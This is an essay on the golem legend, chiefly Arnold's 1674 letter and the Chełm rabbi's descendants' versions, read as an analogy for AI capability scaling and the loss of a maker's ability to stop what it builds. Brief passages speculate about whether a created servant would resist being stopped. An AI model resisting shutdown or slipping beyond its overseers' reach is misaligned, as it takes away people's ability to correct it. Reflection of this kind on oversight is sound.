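# The golem that grows beyond its maker's reach as an image of capability scaling

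## What a golem is, and what capability scaling means

A golem, in Jewish tradition, is a human figure of earth that comes to life when someone learned in sacred lore recites or writes Hebrew letters or a name of God. Stories about golems run from the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and legend from late antiquity, to present-day films and games. In one story, a late addition to the legend, the golem is a household servant that grows a little every day until its maker can no longer reach the word on its forehead to stop it. The story invites comparison with artificial intelligence, though how well the comparison holds depends on the details of both. Developers make each generation of AI systems more capable than the last, largely by building at a larger scale, and it is an open question how well anyone will be able to check and stop these systems.

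### The word, and Rava's speechless man

The word *golem* occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where the speaker tells God about a time before birth. The translation in Sefaria's source collection *The Golem* reads "Your eyes saw my unformed limbs". Gelbin's *The Golem* (2021) gives "shapeless mass" and "embryo" as common renderings. Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, wrote most of the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*. According to him, the rabbis of the Talmud later used the word for anything unformed and imperfect, and philosophers used it for matter without form.

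A Talmudic passage (Sanhedrin 38b) describes Adam's creation hour by hour. In the first hour God gathers the dust, in the second the dust becomes a golem, in the third the limbs stretch out, and a soul enters only in the fourth. A golem in this sense is a stage on the way to a person. Another rabbinic text gives the unformed Adam a body that reaches from one end of the world to the other, so a giant golem is an old idea. But God makes that golem, it is a giant from the start, and its size causes no trouble.

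The later legends go back to a different, very short passage, Sanhedrin 65b. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished. Then, in the translation in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rava "created a man and sent him to R. Zeira". Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a colleague made him, and says, "Return to your dust!" The passage next describes two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, who study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve, obtain a calf by doing so, and eat it.

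The Aramaic text calls Rava's creature only *gavra*, "man"; the label "golem" came centuries later. His silence reveals that he is artificial. Several later writers took silence as the mark of such beings, reasoning that a maker can supply a body that moves but not the intellectual soul that speech requires. Others disagreed and described golems that could talk. The first outsider to examine the man, rather than Rava, ends him with one sentence, and there is no sign that this was hard.

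Scholars differ about the tone of the passage. Scholem takes the man and the calf as evidence for Rava's claim about the righteous. Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin* (2016), his introduction to a museum catalogue, reads them as mockery of human fantasies of omnipotence. In his reading, one rabbi gets a man who cannot talk, and two others try to make a man but manage only a calf. The claim about the other two seems doubtful, since nothing in the passage suggests that Hanina and Oshaya wanted anything other than a calf, and they make one every week.

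### A rite with no practical use

The Book of Creation (in Hebrew, *Sefer Yetzirah*) is short and cryptic. Scholars disagree about when and where its author lived, and about whether the surviving book is the one in the Talmud's story. In it, God makes the world out of ten numbers and the Hebrew alphabet, carving, weighing and combining the twenty-two letters. A reader who takes this literally may conclude that a person who knew the right combinations could create in the same way on a smaller scale. The Hasidei Ashkenaz, circles of Jewish pietists in the Rhineland, drew that conclusion in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and it was among them that "golem" became the fixed name for an artificial man.

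Eleazar of Worms, the last major scholar of the movement, who died in the 1230s or shortly before, left instructions, which Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem* gives in English. The participants, who must work in twos or threes, purify themselves and put on white clothes. They take unploughed soil from the mountains, knead it with "living water" and shape a body. Then they recite letters over it, limb by limb, going through 221 "gates", or pairs of letters, and joining the letters to each of the vowels and to the letters of God's four-letter name. Twenty-two letters make 22 × 21 ÷ 2 = 231 pairs, and another text from the movement gives 231, so Eleazar's 221 reflects either a different way of counting or a mistake. In other accounts the participants walk around the figure "as in a dance". To undo the work, they walk the other way and recite the same combinations backwards, and the golem sinks down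 again.

Schäfer writes that such a golem "had no practical functionality" and that the rite served only to show that the pietists had the power to create. Bilski notes in *Jewish Mysticism* that the makers returned the golem to lifeless matter right after it came to life. Scholem goes further and doubts that the mystics cared about a physical result at all. He describes making a golem as an ecstatic experience that was the culmination of a course of study.

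The rite's danger was to the person reciting it. Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century mystic, warned that anyone who mispronounced the letter belonging to a limb would injure that limb in his own body. The golem lasted only as long as the ceremony, so it had no time to grow into a threat.

### Truth and death

In the best-known stories, erasing one letter from the word on the golem's forehead stops it. The word is *emet* (אמת), Hebrew for "truth", spelled from right to left with the letters aleph, mem and tav. Removing the aleph (א) leaves *met* (מת), "dead". The rabbis of the Talmud had called truth the seal of God, which made it a fitting word for a manufactured man.

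The device is much older than the growing servant. In *Golems and God*, Idel translates a Hebrew text that he dates to between the eighth and eleventh centuries and regards as the first medieval legend about the making of an artificial man. In it, the prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, his son according to legend, study the Book of Creation together for three years, and a man comes into being. His forehead bears the words "YHWH Elohim Emet", which join the names of God to the word for truth, and he is already scraping off the aleph with a knife. When Jeremiah asks why, the man tells a parable about a skilled builder whom the people made king, then deserted when others learned his trade. He warns that people will desert God in the same way if human beings can make a man as God did. Jeremiah and Ben Sira ask what they should do, and he answers, "Turn backward." They do so, and he becomes dust and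 ashes. In a shorter version from the pietists' circle, the created man asks his makers to erase the letter.

This golem talks, reasons better than the two scholars who made him, and wants to be stopped, and he explains how to do it. In Idel's reading, the harm he foresees would come through the public, which might start worshipping the wrong beings. Nobody in the story fears his strength, and everyone, including the golem, can easily reach the letter.

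### The servant that grows

Golems that did useful work came later. In his Jewish Virtual Library article, Scholem traces the first such legends to German Jews of the fifteenth century. By the seventeenth, according to the scholar Joseph Solomon Delmedigo, they were "told by all". Idel finds no emphasis on practical uses before the legends of the seventeenth century. Both accounts can be right if the stories began as scattered tales and took time to spread. Delmedigo's own example, from 1625, is about Solomon ibn Gabirol, a poet of eleventh-century Spain, who made a woman to wait on him. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he showed them that she was not a complete creature and turned her back into the pieces of wood and hinges he had made her from. This golem was useful, but she did not grow and her maker could easily undo her.

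In the surviving texts, the golem's growth first becomes dangerous in the servant legends. The servant "grows from day to day", as Scholem puts it, and someone has to remove the aleph before he overpowers the household. Scholem treats this as a new motif, the unrestrained power of the elements, which had no place in the mystics' rite. He finds it first in stories about Elijah, rabbi of Chełm in Poland, who died in 1583. The earliest printed version is a 1674 letter by Christoph Arnold, a German Christian poet, in which the rabbi can no longer reach the word. The golem of Prague, now more famous, came later. One reason to be careful about calling the story Jewish folklore is that a Christian wrote the earliest printed version. Gelbin considers the usual derivation from old Yiddish popular culture "more than uncertain" and thinks the modern golem tales came at least partly from Christian writers.

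Usefulness probably came before growth for a reason. People keep a golem because it chops wood, and it can outgrow them only if they keep it long enough.

Elijah was a *baal shem*, or "master of the Name", a man believed to know the secret names of God and to work wonders with them. The title is old. Scholem's entry *Ba'Al Shem* quotes Hai Gaon, a Babylonian authority, on a well-known master of the Name whom witnesses saw on the same Sabbath eve in two places several days' journey apart. From the end of the thirteenth century the title also covered writers of amulets, and from the sixteenth many men held it in Germany and Poland. Some, including Elijah, were serious Talmudic scholars. Many of the later ones were popular healers who treated the sick with prayers, incantations and remedies from animals, plants and minerals, and were especially known for curing mental disorders and driving out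 spirits. Modernising Jews of the Enlightenment generally thought them charlatans. Because a baal shem used holy names for practical ends, he is a much more natural maker of a clay servant than a mystic in white clothes who wants to come closer to God.

### Capability, scaling and reach

The AI systems in question are models, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model, not by hand. Training means repeatedly running the program on large amounts of text or other data and adjusting the numbers so that its output improves.

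Capability is what an AI system can do when someone sets it to a task, regardless of what it is inclined to do. A model that can find a security flaw in software has that capability even if it refuses every request to use it. The growth legend is about capability in this sense, since the servant becomes dangerous because he is strong, without any change in his character. Schäfer describes the servant golem as having no will of his own and obeying only the rabbi.

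Scaling means raising capability by using more computing power, more data and a larger model. For example, a developer might train a successor with ten times as many parameters, on more text and with more chips. Writing better instructions for the old model isn't scaling, even if they improve its work. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but it no longer is.

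Oversight means that people or other AI systems check and correct an AI system's work. A programmer exercises oversight by reading code a model wrote before using it, and a company does so by having a second model look for errors in the first one's answers.

Reach is the broader notion, covering whatever a maker can still do to inspect, correct or stop the thing made. In the legend, it is literally how high the rabbi can reach. A company that runs an AI model only on its own computers can switch it off, but once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download, it can withdraw only its own copy. A maker can lose reach even when the stopping mechanism still works. Erasing the aleph would stop a tall golem as well as a short one, but the rabbi has trouble reaching it on a tall one.

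With these terms the comparison fits into two sentences. Something useful grows steadily. The means of stopping it does not grow with it.

AI may differ from the golem in at least three respects. The golem grows every day on its own, but AI may grow only when somebody decides to make it grow. People may also measure AI's growth as it happens, and how well they do so matters. Finally, the story has one rabbi with one golem, whereas many developers are building AI models at the same time.

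## Christoph Arnold's letter of 1674: the golem its maker could not reach

The story of the growing servant first reached print in 1674 in *Sota*, a large scholarly edition, in Latin and Hebrew, of the rabbinic laws on wives whose husbands suspect them of adultery. Johann Christoph Wagenseil, who published it, was a professor at Altdorf, a university town east of Nuremberg. Altdorf was a likely place for such a book. Its university was a centre of Christian Hebraism, the study of Hebrew and Jewish writings by Christian scholars, as *Hebrew printing in Altdorf* explains, and at one time a rabbi taught Hebrew there.

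The poet Arnold was one of several people who contributed material to Wagenseil's *Sota*. Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* describes him as a folklorist, though the word did not yet exist. He sent Wagenseil a set of notes that mention the golem. In them he passes on what he had heard about Polish Jews, and he does not claim to have seen a golem himself. The rabbi in his story had died some ninety years earlier. Christian readers of the time could also find hostile accounts of golems. Gelbin mentions Samuel Brenz, a convert from Judaism who reportedly attributed golems to Jewish sorcery earlier in the century. Arnold's own tone is fairly flat, as if he were describing an ordinary foreign custom.

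### The custom and the accident

Arnold describes a general custom before he mentions any particular rabbi. In the English version that Culture.pl quotes, Polish Jews say certain prayers, observe certain holy days and shape a man out of clay. Then they speak the *shem hamephorash*, the explicit name of God, over the figure, and it comes to life. It cannot talk, but it understands what people say to it and obeys them. It does all kinds of housework, and its owners do not let it leave the house.

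They write the word for truth on its forehead, as in the older legends. The golem is very small at first, but it grows every day until it is larger than anyone in the house. By then its strength threatens them all, so they quickly rub out the word's first letter, aleph, and the golem collapses into clay. Arnold presents it as ordinary practice for households to make a golem, use it, and get rid of it when it gets too big.

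Arnold then describes an exception, a baal shem in Poland called Rabbi Elias, whose golem grew so large that he "could no longer reach his forehead". To trick it into bending down, the rabbi told the golem, who was his servant, to take off his shoes (boots, in some versions). When it bent down, he erased the letter on its forehead. The golem turned back into mud, and its whole weight fell on the rabbi, who was sitting on a bench, and crushed him.

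Arnold gives only the name Elias. Scholars take him to be Elijah of Chełm, about whom little is known. Leiman (2007), in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*, places him in 1564 among a group of distinguished rabbis who allowed an *agunah*, a woman still bound to an absent husband, to remarry. That makes the birth date of 1550 in Culture.pl's article hard to believe, since he would have been about fourteen. Later writers confused him with another Elijah Baal Shem, Elijah Loanz of Worms. Because Loanz studied under Judah Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, some people came to think that a pupil of Loew's had made a golem. According to Leiman, Elijah of Chełm was not Loew's pupil and, as far as anyone knows, never went to Prague.

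There seems to be no evidence outside the legend for how Elijah died. His descendants told a milder story, in which he removes the holy name in time and escapes with a scarred face. Their version makes it unlikely that Arnold invented the growing golem, but it does not show where he got the fatal ending.

### Forehead or amulet, fast or feast

Accounts of the letter in English disagree about several details, and a couple of them affect how the story works.

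Gelbin has the household write the word on an amulet. But Culture.pl's version, Jacob Grimm's German reprinting of 1808, and *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011), a blog post that reproduces and summarises the printed Latin page, all put it on the forehead, which is very probably right. The position matters because the forehead rises out of reach as the golem grows. If the word had been on the golem's foot, anyone could still have wiped out the aleph. The tellers kept the forehead from older legends, in which the created man stays the size of a man, so the word remains within reach.

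The holy days are harder to settle. Culture.pl has "feast days" and Gelbin has religious festivals, while Grimm has fast days. Fasting seems more likely, because the people in the story are about to use the most sacred name, and the medieval pietists also purified themselves before their rite. A feast would serve no obvious purpose. If it was a fast, somebody had to go hungry, perhaps for several days, every time the household wanted a new golem, which would be a reason to keep the old one a little longer.

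*On the Golem of Chelm* describes the golem as made of lime, while the other sources have clay. "Lime" is probably a misreading of the Latin word *limus*, which means mud.

Gelbin's summary is accurate but leaves out the boots. In it, the rabbi tries to lay the golem to rest, and the golem falls over and crushes him. Someone who reads only the summary could easily imagine a struggle.

### No rebellion

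The golem in Arnold's story does housework, stays indoors, and bends down to take off its master's shoes when he tells it to. It never refuses an order or attacks anyone, but people fear it because it is strong. The only injury in the story happens after the golem has turned back into clay.

The rabbi is also well informed. He can see the golem growing a little each day in his own house. He knows which letter to erase and, if Arnold is right that the custom was general, what other households do. When he erases the aleph, the golem dies at once, as it would have a month earlier.

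The rabbi's mistake was waiting. Arnold doesn't explain the delay, but the rabbi may have had ordinary reasons for it. A bigger golem can carry more wood, and replacing it means more prayers and probably more fasting. The golem is also only slightly taller each morning than it was the day before, so waiting one more day never looks foolish. These are guesses about a man in a legend, but they show that a rabbi could make this mistake without being stupid, simply because he found his servant useful.

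It also matters that the maker has only one way to stop the golem. The Jewish Museum Berlin says of the servant golems of later legend that outside violence cannot kill them and that only the maker can end one, by revoking the charm. Arnold states no such rule, but nobody in his story tries to destroy the golem by force.

### Height and reach

Let *h*(*t*) be the height of the golem's forehead above the floor after *t* days, and let *R* be the greatest height the rabbi can reach, which stays constant. He can erase the letter as long as *h*(*t*) ≤ *R*, so his deadline is the day on which *h*(*t*) = *R*.

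Arnold gives no measurements, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the forehead starts at 0.5 metres, the rabbi can reach 2.1 metres, and the golem grows by 2 centimetres a day. Then

*h*(*t*) = 0.5 + 0.02*t*,

and the forehead has 1.6 metres to go. At 2 centimetres a day that takes 80 days.

"Grows each day" could also mean that the golem grows in proportion to its size, as a debt does at compound interest. Suppose its height doubles every 40 days. Then

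*h*(*t*) = 0.5 × 2^(*t*/40),

and the deadline comes after 40 × log₂(2.1/0.5) days, which is about 83.

The two deadlines are only three days apart, but the rabbi would see the two golems grow very differently. The doubling golem grows by less than 1 centimetre a day at first and by almost 4 centimetres a day at the end. It is the shorter of the two every day up to the deadline, so anyone comparing their heights would worry about the wrong one, or at least worry about it too early.

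A rabbi who measures the doubling golem carefully can still misjudge when it will outgrow his reach. It grows about 9.5 centimetres in its first ten days. If he assumes it will keep growing at that rate, he will expect it to outgrow his reach around day 169, roughly twice as late as it will.

The maker might use a simpler alarm and act when the golem's forehead is level with his own eyes, say at 1.5 metres. Arnold's households do something close to this. They get rid of a golem when it has outgrown the people in the house, relying on a person's ability to reach well above his own head. The alarm works for both golems, but it gives much less time with the doubling one.

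| | Grows 2 cm a day | Doubles every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead on day 40 | 1.3 m | 1.0 m |
| Forehead at eye level (1.5 m) | day 50 | day 63 |
| Forehead at the limit of reach (2.1 m) | day 80 | day 83 |
| Warning, from eye level to the limit | 30 days | 19 days |
| Forehead ten days past the limit | 2.3 m | 2.5 m |
| Added weight from those ten days | 31% | 68% |

If the rabbi is ten days late, the letter is 20 centimetres out of reach in the steady case and 40 centimetres in the doubling case. Standing on a 40-centimetre stool gives him 20 more days against the steady golem and 10 against the doubling one. Putting a second stool on top of the first gives him another 20 days in the steady case but fewer than 9 in the doubling case. To gain 40 days against a golem that doubles in 40 days, he would have to double his reach.

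### The weight of the clay

Reach is only half of the problem, and it isn't the half that kills him.

If the golem keeps its proportions as it grows, it gets wider and thicker as well as taller, so its weight rises with the cube of its height. A golem twice as tall weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far when it collapses. The energy of the collapse is proportional to weight times height, so it is sixteen times as great.

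If the clay weighs 100 kilograms when the forehead is at 1.5 metres, roughly the weight of a short person made of clay, the golem weighs less than 4 kilograms on the first day. Erasing the letter then leaves a lump that a child could sweep up. When the forehead reaches 2.1 metres, the golem weighs about 274 kilograms. Ten days later, the steady golem weighs about 361 kilograms and the doubling one about 461. The doubling golem's weight doubles about every thirteen days, so any ten-day delay adds 68 per cent.

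This means the story contains two separate dangers. The first is that the golem grows too tall for its maker to reach the word. This happens on a definite day, and the day before, he can still do everything he could do at the start. The second is that stopping the golem does more harm the longer he waits. This danger grows every day from the first, even while he can still reach the word easily.

Either danger can exist without the other. A golem of straw might grow until nobody could reach its forehead, but if somebody did manage to erase the letter, its collapse would do little harm. A golem of lead that stopped growing at 1.5 metres would always be within its maker's reach, but it could still crush him if he stood in front of it while erasing the letter.

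With clay, the weight probably becomes dangerous before the letter is out of reach. Suppose a man could survive at most 100 kilograms of falling clay. Then the last day he could safely erase the letter while standing underneath is day 50 for the steady golem and day 63 for the doubling one, but he can reach it until day 80 or 83. For several weeks in between, the rabbi can still touch the letter but would die if he erased it. If he considers only his reach, he will believe throughout those weeks that he has time left.

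One objection is that Arnold says ordinary households let their golems outgrow everyone in the house, yet he mentions no injuries. By the numbers above, some of those households should have lost people. Perhaps they acted sooner than he suggests, but a better explanation may be that someone who stands beside a golem and reaches up to wipe its forehead can step back as it collapses. The weight harms only whoever is underneath, and Rabbi Elias was underneath because of how he brought the forehead within reach.

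### The boots

The trick with the boots is a clever way to get the letter back within reach. The rabbi can no longer reach the golem's forehead, so he orders the golem to take off his boots, which makes it bend down. This is ordinary work for a servant, so he has every reason to expect the golem to do it.

The rabbi uses a pretext, though he could have simply ordered the golem to bend down and let him erase the letter. This suggests that he, or whoever told the story, was not certain the golem would obey an order to help end itself. In the earlier legend of Jeremiah and Ben Sira, the created man wants his makers to undo him, so they don't have to deceive him as Arnold's rabbi deceives the golem.

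The rabbi's trick of ordering the golem to take off his boots works only if the golem obeys and doesn't realize that bending down will put the letter within his reach. Arnold's golem meets both conditions. If it had refused or guessed the purpose of the order, the rabbi would have had no other plan for reaching the letter. Using a stool would be worse in some ways, but it would work even on a golem that had stopped taking orders, provided that it stood still.

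The trick also has a limit even if the golem obeys perfectly. Suppose the golem's forehead drops to 40 per cent of its standing height when it bends over the rabbi's feet, and the seated rabbi can reach 1.5 metres above the floor. He can then erase the letter until the golem's standing forehead height is 3.75 metres, though the golem would have trouble fitting in the house long before then. This moves the deadline from day 80 to about day 162 for the steady golem, but only from day 83 to day 116 for the doubling golem.

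By then it would weigh more than one and a half tonnes. The trick lets a rabbi stop the golem later but doesn't reduce its weight, so if he waited as long as the trick allowed, more than five times as much weight would fall on him as at his first deadline. He would also have to sit on a bench with the golem bent over him, which is about the worst place to be when it collapses.

The golem understands speech, so he could have given it a better order, which was to lie down on the floor while he knelt behind its head and erased the letter. Like the order about the boots, this depends on the golem's obedience, but it would have let him reach the letter without the clay falling on him.

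## The Chełm rabbi's descendants: a golem stopped in time

Elijah of Chełm's descendants passed down a milder story than Arnold's, and two of them left writings about his golem.

Elijah, who died in 1583, was the son of Aaron Judah. He joined Solomon Luria, one of the great Talmudists of the century, and other rabbis in the 1564 ruling. According to Leiman, Jews commonly made pilgrimages to Elijah's grave in Chełm until the Second World War. No known source from his lifetime mentions a golem.

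The relevant descendants are Zvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718), a rabbi and legal authority, and his son Jacob Emden (1697–1776) of Altona, near Hamburg. Reference works often describe Elijah as the grandfather of Ashkenazi, who calls him by a Hebrew word that can mean either "my grandfather" or "my ancestor". The blog post *Golems, forgeries and images of disrobed women in rabbinic literature* (2010) shows that this cannot be right, because a son of Elijah would have been in his seventies when Ashkenazi was born. The post also quotes Emden's autobiography in Hebrew, where Ashkenazi's grandfather Ephraim ha-Kohen marries the daughter of one of Elijah's grandsons. That puts Ashkenazi five generations below Elijah and Emden six. Ashkenazi was born 73 years after Elijah died, so any story he knew had passed through other people.

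### A tenth man for prayer

In *Chakham Tzvi* 93, a responsum (a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law), Ashkenazi asks whether a man made with the Book of Creation can count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten that prayers such as Kaddish require. He cites Rava's speechless man and adds that people reported that his ancestor Elijah had made a similar one.

He argues for counting the golem by analogy with adoption. The Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, because the Bible credits Michal with five sons whom her sister Merab bore. Similarly, what a righteous man makes with his hands might count as his offspring, and so as one of the children of Israel. The argument against counting the golem comes from a verse in which God is to be sanctified "within the children of Israel", which seems to exclude a manufactured man.

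Ashkenazi concludes that a golem does not count toward the ten men needed for prayer, because Zeira turned Rava's man back into dust. This was not murder, since the biblical ban on bloodshed can be read as protecting only a human being formed inside another. But Ashkenazi reasons that Zeira would not have destroyed something useful, and the man would have been useful if he could serve as the tenth.

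The weak step is the assumption that usefulness would have saved the golem. Sefaria's *Torah on the Town* reproduces a later rabbinic commentator's objection that the harm a golem can do may outweigh the good. The commentator cites the damage that Ashkenazi's son described. He also finds it odd to ask whether a golem counts towards a minyan, because a creature that cannot speak has only an animal's soul, and nobody counts animals.

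### Who wrote that the golem grew

An essay in *Sapir* (2023), a Jewish journal, quotes a story about a growing golem and credits it to Ashkenazi's Responsum 93, which contains no growth, fear or injury. The quotation begins much as Ashkenazi's remark about Elijah does, but nothing after its ellipsis is in the responsum. That second part describes a golem that "grew larger and stronger because of the Name", which was written on parchment and fastened to its forehead. Elijah becomes afraid, summons his courage and tears the parchment off. The golem collapses like a clod of earth and scratches his face as it falls.

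The growth passage that can be traced is Emden's. It appears in his collection of responsa, *She'elat Ya'avetz* (II:82), and Leiman translates it. Emden mentions the story as an aside, saying he heard it "from my father's holy mouth", meaning from Ashkenazi. Sefaria's collection *The Golem* also credits the scratched face to Emden, as does the rabbinic commentator, who was discussing Ashkenazi's responsum but turned to Emden's book for that detail.

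The confusion is understandable because both men wrote responsa on golems and the minyan. The parchment wording in *Sapir* may come from another of Emden's books. Leiman points to three parallel passages, in works printed in 1748, 1768 and 1896 (Emden's autobiography), but it is unsettled which of them, if any, is the source.

### Acting on a forecast

In Emden's passage, Elijah sees the golem "growing larger and larger" and fears that it will "destroy the universe". He removes the holy name embedded in its forehead, and the golem returns to dust, but it scars his face as he pulls the name out.

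The golem has not hurt anyone when Elijah decides to destroy it, and he apparently reaches its forehead without a trick. He acts because he is afraid of what it will become. Once it is destroyed, nobody can find out whether he was right or threw away a good servant for nothing.

He acts early but is still hurt. With the figures invented for Arnold's golem, one whose forehead is at 1.2 metres weighs about 51 kilograms, and its collapse releases roughly a ninth of the energy of one that has grown to 2.1 metres. The smaller collapse could plausibly scratch a man's face without killing him.

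It is less clear whether the golem resisted. In Leiman's translation it injures Elijah as he removes the name, which could mean a blow or an accident. The passage in *Sapir* attributes the scratch to the fall. In Sefaria's summary the golem fights back, and in Gelbin's version it slaps its maker. Only these two modern paraphrases clearly describe resistance. If they are right, this is a more important difference from Arnold's version than the ending, because Arnold's golem obeys to the last. But the scar is poor evidence that the golem wanted to survive, since the clay falling on Elijah after he removed the name could have caused it.

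### The golem that only worked

Another account of Elijah's golem does not mention growth. An anonymous Polish kabbalist, a student of Jewish mysticism, writes that he heard from respectable people about a Rabbi Elijah, a master of the Name, who made a creature that did hard work for him for a long time. The word *emet* hung from its neck. Elijah eventually removed it "for a certain reason", and the creature turned to dust.

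Some writers date this account to about 1630–1650, which would make it the oldest known report of Elijah's golem, a generation or more older than Arnold's letter. Others date it to about 1730–1750, which would make it roughly as old as Emden's books. The earlier date is much more likely because the kabbalist describes Elijah as a man who lived close to his own time, which fits someone writing fifty or sixty years after 1583 far better than someone writing a century after that.

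Some modern summaries of the kabbalist's account add daily growth and an erased aleph, but the passage has neither. The Jewish Encyclopedia similarly implies that all golems grew when it says of the medieval belief in them that "the golem grew in size".

| Version | Growth | What the maker removes | Can he reach it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous kabbalist, probably 1630–1650 | None mentioned | The word *emet*, from the neck | Yes | None mentioned |
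| Arnold, 1674 | Daily, until it is too tall | The letter aleph, from the forehead | Only by a trick | Maker crushed |
| Ashkenazi, responsum 93 | None mentioned | Not described | Not described | None mentioned |
| Emden, in Leiman's translation | "Larger and larger" | The name of God, from the forehead | Yes | Maker's face scarred |
| Passage in Sapir | Larger and stronger, because of the Name | Parchment with the Name, from the forehead | Yes | Maker's face scratched |

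The kabbalist doesn't say what the "certain reason" was. He may have known about the growth and left it out, or Elijah may have had a different motive, such as fear of the authorities. In Chełm itself, people later told of a golem that did the rabbi's chores and stood in the market with an axe to protect Jews from peasants. In that version, Elijah unmade the golem because the local landowner had heard how strong it was, not because of its size.

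### Why it grows

Arnold doesn't explain why the golem grows, and neither does Emden in the passage Leiman translates. In the parchment version, the Name that brings the golem to life also makes it grow. If so, Elijah cannot keep the servant at its present size, because it will keep growing while the Name is on its forehead and turn to dust if he removes the Name.

The essay in Sapir goes further, arguing that making a golem requires the divine name and that anyone who uses it loses control, because the name "transcends your control to begin with". The story it quotes is a bad example of this, since Elijah stops the golem by removing the name.

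Idel compares Simon Magus, a magician in early Christian literature, with later Jewish mystics. Simon boasts that by his own power he turned air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh, made a boy, and turned him back into air. For most of the later mystics, Idel writes, the power lies much more in the words they have received than in themselves. This comparison supports the weaker claim that a maker who works with received words might well know how to start and stop a golem without being able to choose how strong it gets.

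But the Name cannot fully explain the growth. The man whom Jeremiah and Ben Sira made had God's names on his forehead and stayed the size of a man, though he existed only for the length of one conversation. The kabbalist's golem wore its word for a long time and, as far as the text shows, did not grow either.

Scholem instead attributes the growth to the golem's material, through the unrestrained power of the elements. His Jewish Virtual Library article also cites an older legend in which Adam, still a body without a soul, sees all the generations to come. Scholem takes this to suggest a hidden power in the golem, bound up with the earth it came from. This would explain why Solomon ibn Gabirol's maid, built of wood and hinges, never grew. The mystics' golems were also made of earth, but they did not last long enough to grow. No teller of the Chełm story mentions the elements, so this explanation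 is Scholem's own interpretation of the motif.

The giant Adam of rabbinic legend offers a third possibility. Krawczyk, in *Golem* (2007), a Polish study of the golem legend's roots, connects the golem's power with its enormous size and the forces of the earth. He quotes a text in which the first man reaches from the earth to the sky. The terrified angels ask God whether the world has two powers, one in heaven and one on earth. God lays a hand on Adam and shrinks him to a thousand measures.

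The text does not explain what the hand did. Krawczyk supposes that it stands for God giving Adam the *neshamah*, the higher soul. If so, the servant might keep growing because a human maker can supply only the lower, vital soul, which leaves nothing to limit the golem's size. But a supposition is weak support for this explanation, and neither Arnold nor Emden mentions Adam.

The legend of Adam does help explain Emden's odd phrase about the universe. A golem too big for the house would threaten the household at most. Fear for the universe makes more sense if Emden or his father had in mind a golem that could fill the world, as Adam had.

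The two stories also involve different fears. The angels fear a rival to God, and they do not accuse Adam of breaking anything. In another legend that Krawczyk quotes, God leaves Adam unfinished until the rest of creation is done, so that nobody can say Adam helped. Elijah, by contrast, fears destruction. God can also make Adam smaller and keep him, while Elijah can only let the golem grow or turn it to dust.

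### Christian print and Jewish talk

Gelbin argues that the modern golem tale has partly Christian origins, with Arnold's letter as its template, and that Emden's milder ending is a "significant departure" from that letter. In 1714 Johann Jakob Schudt, a Christian scholar of Jewish customs, retraced the earlier Christian reports and treated Rabbi Elias's golem as a sign of sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". Gelbin thinks Schudt's history of the legend still underlies scholarship.

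The dates support her argument. Apart from Emden, the early Jewish writers who mention Elijah's golem, including the kabbalist and Ashkenazi, say nothing about growth. Jehiel Heilprin, a chronicler who died in 1746, wrote only that Elijah created a man by means of names (he also confused Elijah with the rabbi of Worms, a mistake that Leiman traces through later books as far as 1997). The earliest of the parallel passages that Leiman lists from Emden's works was printed in 1748, 74 years after Arnold's letter. Emden lived beside a large German city, and a Christian version could have reached him or his father.

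Silence is weak evidence here, however. Ashkenazi's responsum leaves out the golem's growth, although his son heard that story from him. The responsum is about who counts towards a minyan, so it has no need to mention the golem's height. Heilprin covers the whole affair in a few words. The kabbalist's silence matters more because he describes the golem's work and its end, but he also declines to give the reason for that end.

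The way the two growing golems are stopped is better evidence that the story was originally Jewish. Arnold's rabbi erases a letter, as in the legend of Jeremiah and Ben Sira. Emden's removes the name of God, which recalls stories that Scholem describes as widespread in Italy from the tenth century. In those stories, people revive the dead by putting parchment with God's name in their mouths or on their arms, and removing it kills them again. If Emden's father had taken the story from Arnold, he would have had to drop the boots, let the rabbi live and replace the letter with an older Jewish device. It is simpler to suppose that several versions were circulating and that Arnold heard one of them, especially since he presented it as a story Polish Jews told. On balance, Jews were probably telling the story of the growing golem before Christians printed it. Gelbin's account of how the story spread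 afterwards is better supported.

The fatal ending is harder to place. A Christian reader might have enjoyed seeing a Jewish magician die by his own magic, but a family might have preferred an ancestor who escaped with a scar. Elijah's descendants seem to have been protective of him. In 1784 Saul Berlin, Ashkenazi's great-grandson, wrote a satire mocking belief in golems, but he gave the golem to a Rabbi Naftali rather than Elijah. The 2010 blog post guesses that Berlin was unwilling to mock his own family.

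## Jacob Grimm's version of 1808 and the retellings after it

Arnold's letter appeared in a scholarly book in Latin and Hebrew. German Romantic writers took up a short German version, which Jacob Grimm published in 1808 in the *Zeitung für Einsiedler* ("Journal for Hermits"). Grimm was 23, and the first volume of the fairy tales he collected with his brother came out four years later. The poet and novelist Achim von Arnim edited the journal, which belonged to a circle of Romantics in Heidelberg.

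### One careless man

Like Arnold, Grimm describes a custom and then an accident. The custom is almost the same in both accounts. Households rub out the letter when the golem's growth begins to frighten them.

Grimm leaves Rabbi Elias out of his account of the accident. He tells only of someone who carelessly let his golem grow so tall that he could no longer reach its forehead. In great fear, the man tries the trick with the boots, and the clay crushes him as it did Arnold's rabbi. Grimm calls him only "the Jew".

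Arnold gives no reason for the delay. Grimm attributes it to *Sorglosigkeit*, which can mean either carelessness or freedom from worry. The second sense fits the story better, because a forgetful man would have to forget every day for weeks with the golem standing in front of him. If he wasn't worried, he could watch it grow and do nothing. Grimm's other households stay safe because they are afraid of their golems, but this man becomes afraid only after the letter is out of reach.

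The word also shifts the blame to one man, who fails to follow a custom that works. Arnold's readers may instead wonder whether the custom itself is dangerous, since it killed a rabbi who was an expert in holy names. Grimm's version is more comforting but less convincing, because every household with a strong servant has the same reason to keep that servant another day.

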